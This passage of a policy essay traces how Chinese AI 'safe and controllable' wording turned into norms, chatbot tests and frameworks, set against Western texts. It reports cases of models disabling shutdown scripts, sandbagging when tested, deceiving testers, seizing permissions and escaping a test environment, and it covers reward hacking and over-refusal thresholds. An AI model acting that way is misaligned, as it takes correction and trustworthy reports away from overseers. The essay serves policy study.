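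The argument works for many problems. A firm that learns to write better objectives for a trading program will probably be better prepared when it builds a more capable one. But some precautions make sense only if the larger fear is justified. For example, there is little reason to confine a program that captions photographs. Tests on today's systems also cannot rule out the "treacherous turn" that Huang Tiejun and his colleagues later discussed.

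Timing also mattered to the council. It agreed with what it called the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, which was a safer forecast in 2016 than it is now. Its covering letter described machines with broad human-level intelligence as very unlikely within 20 years.

Readers at the time disagreed about how seriously the council had taken the subject. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report "very promising" and highlighted its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage comparing AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He thought the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that officials had chosen the milder one to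 avoid alarming the public.

The council treated long-term risk as a legitimate subject for research but not as a reason to change policy. Three years later, the Beijing Principles similarly encouraged research on superintelligence but set no requirements for developers.

### Comparing like with like

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a technical paper and the 2017 Plan is a cabinet instruction, so it is unsurprising that the paper proposes changes to training and the Plan proposes supervision. It would be fairer to compare the Plan with the White House survey, and Chinese technical papers with Western ones.

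The Plan and the survey have much in common, including concern about jobs, cybersecurity and self-driving cars. The clearest differences are that the State Council relies more on government supervision and takes an interest in public opinion.

The technical papers are even closer. TC260's 2019 white paper includes two of the four difficulties NITRD listed in 2016: the huge number of possible states and learning after release. The committee may have taken them from the American plan, but both were also common knowledge among engineers.

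In their 2020 survey, Wu, Huang and Gong reported that China, the European Union and the United States had all launched major initiatives on AI ethics or governance. Their American example was a 2019 executive order that called for a plan for technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. Of these adjectives, only "reliable" also appears in the Chinese phrase. This is weak evidence of a difference in thinking, though, because the Governance Principles also call for robustness and trustworthiness.

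The three researchers also mentioned Tencent's 2018 AI principles, the last of which is "controllable". But their list of common values has "safety and reliability" and no separate entry for control. They took the list from Zeng's 2018 comparison, which treated controllability as part of safety. These Chinese scientists, at least, saw being controllable as one aspect of a safe system rather than a separate goal.

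In technical research they found China roughly level with other countries, with some strengths and weaknesses:

- **Attacks and defences.** A team from Tsinghua University won both the attack and the defence sections of a 2017 competition that Google Brain organised. Baidu worked with two American universities to find weaknesses in AI that self-driving cars use to interpret laser scans.
- **Explainability.** Chinese researchers had proposed new methods, but companies needed to do more to put them into open-source tools. IBM had released a toolkit with eight methods of explanation and two ways of measuring how good the explanations were.
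- **Fairness.** The field's main conference had attracted more than 500 people, but few Chinese AI researchers knew of it.

In this survey, three scientists describe their own country's work, and winning a competition is weak evidence of the safety of products on sale. Still, they listed weaknesses, and their examples show Chinese and Western researchers working on the same technical problems, sometimes together. They were less reliable on diplomacy, writing that several governments had not yet taken any joint action on AI ethics, although dozens had adopted the OECD's recommendation in May 2019. They may have meant something more binding.

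The two groups described reward hacking slightly differently. Amodei and his colleagues attributed it to a loophole in the designer's objective. Wu and colleagues wrote that "a malicious agent" could get around ethical constraints by tricking the reward mechanism. That makes the machine sound like an intruder, which fits the Chinese habit of discussing AI safety alongside attacks. But the wording may just be loose, since Wu and colleagues went on to describe the same loopholes.

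### Later changes to the OECD text

Some of the remaining differences narrowed after 2019. When the OECD revised its recommendation in May 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The 2019 version had recommended only safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", where appropriate. The new provision is close to the right to halt an AI system at any time, which the Chinese expert committee included in its September 2021 norms.

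The revised OECD principle on safety also calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression. CAICT had counted the spread of information by AI as a type of *anquan* risk in 2018, when a Western reader would probably have found it out of place in a paper on safety. The OECD's condition about free expression is an important difference, because CAICT listed censorship among the useful applications of AI.

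## Did the safety wording lead to rules and tests?

Chinese companies now have to test some AI systems before offering them to the public, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The most detailed tests apply to chatbots and similar services, and mainly check for forbidden content. The rules for these tests developed from older internet regulation and cite neither the 2017 Plan nor the Governance Principles as their basis. The expert committee's ethical norms of 2021 cite both but have no penalties. As of November 2026, China still had no general law on AI.

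### The right to stop a machine

The committee issued its norms on 25 September 2021. They apply to officials, researchers, suppliers and users, and one of their six basic requirements is to keep AI "controllable and trustworthy". Here "controllable" means under human command. In CSET's English version, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the clause gives people "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time" and ends, "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

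"Terminate" is slightly too strong as a translation of *zhongzhi* (中止), the word used in the Chinese text by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. *Zhongzhi* means to suspend something or break it off. For example, a passenger who presses the emergency button on a driverless bus needs only the right to suspend the ride. Another word with the same pronunciation, 终止, means to end something for good.

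The norms give this right to "humans" in general, so it is unclear who decides if the passenger wants to stop the bus and the bus company does not. Article 17 helps a little, because it tells suppliers to be ready at any time to assist "relevant parties" who lawfully intervene in a system. Suppliers should also monitor their systems, prepare for emergencies and plan how to compensate people for losses.

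The duties on testing are brief. Suppliers should monitor quality and must not sell products below quality standards, and users should evaluate a product before using it. The committee set no test method or pass mark and named no inspector. CSET's introduction notes that the document specifies no means of enforcing the norms and mentions no punishments. A company that sold a robot without a stop button would have violated the norms but faced legal trouble only if it also broke another rule, such as a product safety standard.

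### Tests for chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) in July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out. Six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, co-issued the measures.

Under Article 17 of the measures, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". A chatbot open to the public usually meets this condition. The authorities punish violations under existing laws, mainly those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend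 the service.

In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document on how to do the assessment. Its tests of a model's answers include these:

| What the tester checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
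| Whether the model refuses questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The main bank of test questions has to cover 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "core socialist values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The others include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets, invasion of privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

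With the smallest samples, a chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. It would have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. Without the limit on refusals, a company could pass with a chatbot that declined to discuss history or politics at all. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside tester, and it submits the report when it files. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

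These tests enforce regulatory reach by keeping public services within limits the state has set, but they reveal little about human command. Nobody tries to switch the model off during the test, so a model that ignored every order to stop could pass. A perfectly obedient model could fail because it would write a banned slogan if asked.

The measures cover only services offered to the public in China. They do not cover a chatbot that a company builds for its own staff or a hospital program that looks for tumours, although the hospital program needs approval as a medical device.

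Since September 2025, labelling rules have required AI-generated content to carry a notice that people can see or hear, and files to carry a hidden label in their metadata. The accompanying standard is mandatory, unlike most Chinese technical standards on AI. The labels make AI content easier to trace, which helps investigators or censors more than engineers trying to find out why a model went wrong.

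### Loss of control in three editions of a framework

TC260 has also published a general framework on AI safety every September since 2024. It lists risks and suggests countermeasures, but it is not legally binding.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes the risk that AI could become uncontrollable in the future, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It lists this risk last among the "ethical risks". The 2017 Plan's long-term concern was social ethics, but the Plan had not connected it with such machines. The 2024 framework made that connection, whether or not TC260 had the Plan in mind.

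The two countermeasures for ethical risks were limited. One was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other was to give AI systems in key sectors efficient emergency controls. These controls could shut down a faulty program at a power station, but would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reached "a certain threshold", and testing systems according to their level of risk. It did not say what the threshold should be.

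The 2025 edition went further. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. As a practical form of engineering controllability, the second edition includes a way to return to an earlier version of a model during development.

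By September 2026, preventing loss of control had become part of one of the five governing principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The principle ends with a 16-character Chinese phrase that also appears in the 2021 norms (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control").

The third edition also treats some loss of control as a defect that models already have. A model pursuing a task may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage describes reported cases in which some models altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working, and others did worse on purpose when they detected a test. In another case, a model trying to improve its score broke out of its test environment and into real systems. TC260 concluded that such behaviour creates new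 problems for controllability, for people's ability to interrupt a system, and for the validity of safety tests.

In 2019 the same committee used "controllability" mainly to mean preventing people from abusing AI, but in 2026 it used the word to discuss the risk that people may be unable to stop a machine.

The other senses of "controllable" persisted. Both the first and third editions warn that some countries may cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, which is the old concern about independence from suppliers. The third also has a section on a "controllable" regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under official supervision.

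A usable test of control would need a more precise definition. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Tsinghua University research centre CISS, found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in Chinese writing. It distinguished two meanings. In the first, the machine stops working according to set rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that wanders into the wrong building is out of control in the first sense, but not in the second if a worker can still switch it off. A tester would need to watch the robot at work to check for the first and try to stop it to check for the second.

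### "AI Plus" and the plans of 2026

The State Council used the old phrase again in August 2025. The English version of its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) makes "security and controllability" a general requirement, and a later passage on global governance calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. In that passage, the words most likely refer to regulatory reach, as they did in 2017. The general requirement is too short to classify.

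*Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), a Science and Technology Daily commentary on the opinions, attributes "uncontrollability" to technical limits, such as models that nobody can explain and answers that are false but convincing. Near the end it calls for "technological autonomy and controllability", where the term refers to national independence. It also recommends using reinforcement learning to build core socialist values into models.

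The opinions add no test and set no penalty. They call for better versions of the existing assessment and filing systems, along with monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. They do set numerical targets for adoption. More than 70 per cent of a broad class of smart devices and AI agents should be in use by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The 2017 Plan had a similar imbalance between adoption targets and safety requirements.

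China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, has more on safety than the previous plan. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), in the newsletter AI Safety in China, it calls for stronger algorithm registration, security assessments and management of risks over a system's whole life. The only specific dangers the newsletter found in the plan were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. At a press conference that March, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, went beyond the plan by saying that AI must "remain under the control of people".

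### Citation or shared words?

A text's stated basis is better evidence of what led to it than a repeated phrase. The phrase's reappearance in later texts does not prove that the earlier ones produced them, because a drafter can pick up a standard phrase from a speech or from habit.

| Later text | Basis it gives | Link to the texts of 2017 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | The 2017 Plan and the Governance Principles | Direct citation |
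| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Four laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and science and technology | A few shared words, such as "transparency" and "reliability" |
| TC260's first framework, 2024 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 | Shared words |
| "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | Xi Jinping Thought and current development policy | Shared words |

The frameworks are at best indirectly linked to the earlier safety wording. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) traces the first two editions to the Global AI Governance Initiative and lists "ensure *anquan kekong*" among the third edition's guiding principles. The Initiative, as CAICT quoted it in a 2024 report, calls for making AI technology more safe, reliable, controllable and fair. The first three adjectives match the earlier wording, but shared vocabulary doesn't show that the wording led to the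 frameworks.

The chatbot assessment can be traced more clearly to rules issued by the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security in November 2018 than to the 2017 Plan. Those rules covered security assessments for internet services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", such as forums, microblogs and live streaming. The 2023 measures reuse that expression almost unchanged, so officials could have written the chatbot requirement without drawing on the Plan.

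### Did China meet the target for 2025?

The 2017 Plan called for China to have an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, along with a capacity for AI *anquan* assessment and *guankong* (control by the authorities).

The ethical part is the easiest to judge, because the 2021 norms came four years before the deadline. Putting them into practice has taken longer. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* describes draft rules that would require ethics reviews of AI research and development that might harm, among other things, health, dignity or the environment. In August 2026 a vice-minister of industry, Xin Guobin, said several cities were trying out ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

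By the end of 2025, China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content, but no general AI law. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reports that the State Council had planned to submit a draft to the legislature in 2024. In its 2025 work plan, the council made only a vague promise to promote legislation, as the South China Morning Post noted, but in its 2026 plan it promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation".

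The legislature seemed less hurried. In March 2026 its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive law and develop safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. It also confirmed that no such law existed yet.

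Meanwhile the legislature has added AI to existing laws. In October 2025 it revised the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, to include a very general article that supports AI research and calls for ethical norms, risk assessment and safety supervision. This process can be slow, even for self-driving cars, which the 2017 Plan had singled out for quick legislation. The Ministry of Public Security included automated driving in a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law in 2021. In May 2026, the State Council still had a draft amendment to that law to submit to the legislature, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

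The Plan asked only for an "initial" system, so the lack of an AI law is not in itself a failure. A Chinese official could reasonably say the legal part of the target was met in time, though a critic could reply that the system is lopsided, with detailed rules for chatbots and very few for other kinds of AI.

It is harder to argue that the capacity to assess AI was in place by the deadline. CAICT wrote in January 2026, just after the deadline, that traditional management methods were poorly suited to AI safety. By July, the authorities had only started to build a safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns behind it included data leaks and false answers.

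Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the internet regulator's technical centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safety guardrails. In the same report, CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a state research institute described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks.

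These gaps are serious because the fifth Governance Principle called for robustness in 2019, and guardrails that fail under a clever prompt are not robust. The industry ministry's count of nearly 200 key AI standards does not show how many of them address safety, since a standard for file formats could count as much as one for testing whether a robot stops when told to.

The control half of the capacity is more developed, at least for public services, because regulators can take a chatbot offline whether or not they understand how it works. By the end of 2025, China had the *guankong* it wanted over companies that serve the public. It had tests for their models' outputs but had only begun to develop tests for what more autonomous systems might do.

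### Slogan or groundwork?

One complaint about the phrase is that it is a slogan. Rogier Creemers compared the whole 2017 Plan to a wish list, and Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China's talk of safety had been "predominantly symbolic rhetoric". They thought the government still gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in words. The adoption targets in the "AI Plus" opinions and the lack of penalties in the 2021 norms support their view.

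The other complaint is that the phrase does have an effect, which is mainly to justify state control. Sheehan and Singer again provide the best evidence, because they found that control of politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. Privacy, discrimination and jobs were secondary reasons. The order of the 31 risks in the chatbot tests suggests the same priority.

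The government is also eager to use the technology it regulates. The 2017 Plan promoted video analysis and biometric identification for the police. In 2025 the State Council called for more AI in "public security early warning", in maintaining national security and in identifying information online. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a tool that the police build for their own use. Article 7 of the ethical norms forbids officials to misuse their powers and tells them to respect privacy, freedom and dignity, but a citizen whom the police wrongly identified could not enforce it in court.

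This second complaint is strong, but the concern about uncontrollable machines can still be sincere. Sheehan and Singer say one of the party's fears is that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. The party's wish to supervise everything gives it a reason to oppose machines that nobody can switch off.

The reply to the sceptics is that vague wording can be a first step towards binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with similar guidance, and some evidence supports them. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards it would need, and some of those on labelling were in force within the following nine months. Ten days after the second edition, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Geopolitechs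 also thought the first edition was mainly useful as a basis for more detailed rules, but noted that the internet regulator had been in no hurry to issue new binding ones.

This argument is good for the frameworks of 2024 and 2025 but weaker for the texts of 2017 to 2019, because the arrival of ChatGPT and the existing rules on internet services explain most of what happened in 2023. The older wording may have made it easier for ministries to agree that AI needed safety assessments, but I doubt it had much influence on what the assessments measure.

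The existing tests might still be useful for other dangers. A tester who can check 1,000 answers for banned political content can also check whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a list of questions cannot show whether a model would disable its own shutdown script. The tester would have to give the model a task, the means to interfere with the script and a reason to do so, and then try to shut the model down.

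Some Chinese scholars want rules built around such worst cases. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). Weng criticises existing research for focusing on how a risk develops and what damage it does, while neglecting the system or person it comes from and its effects on later generations. The proposed remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that tolerate errors. These would make "controllable" easier to measure, but they are a student's proposals, not party policy.

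The case for the earlier committee's influence is strongest on human control of AI. The committee's 2021 sentence on the subject cites the older texts as background, and the same words appeared in Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 and in TC260's third framework two months later. TC260 may have taken them from Xi rather than from the committee. So far the sentence has appeared only in norms, speeches and guidance. If the promised AI law includes it, the drafters will have to decide who can shut a system down and what happens to a company that sells one without a way to do so.
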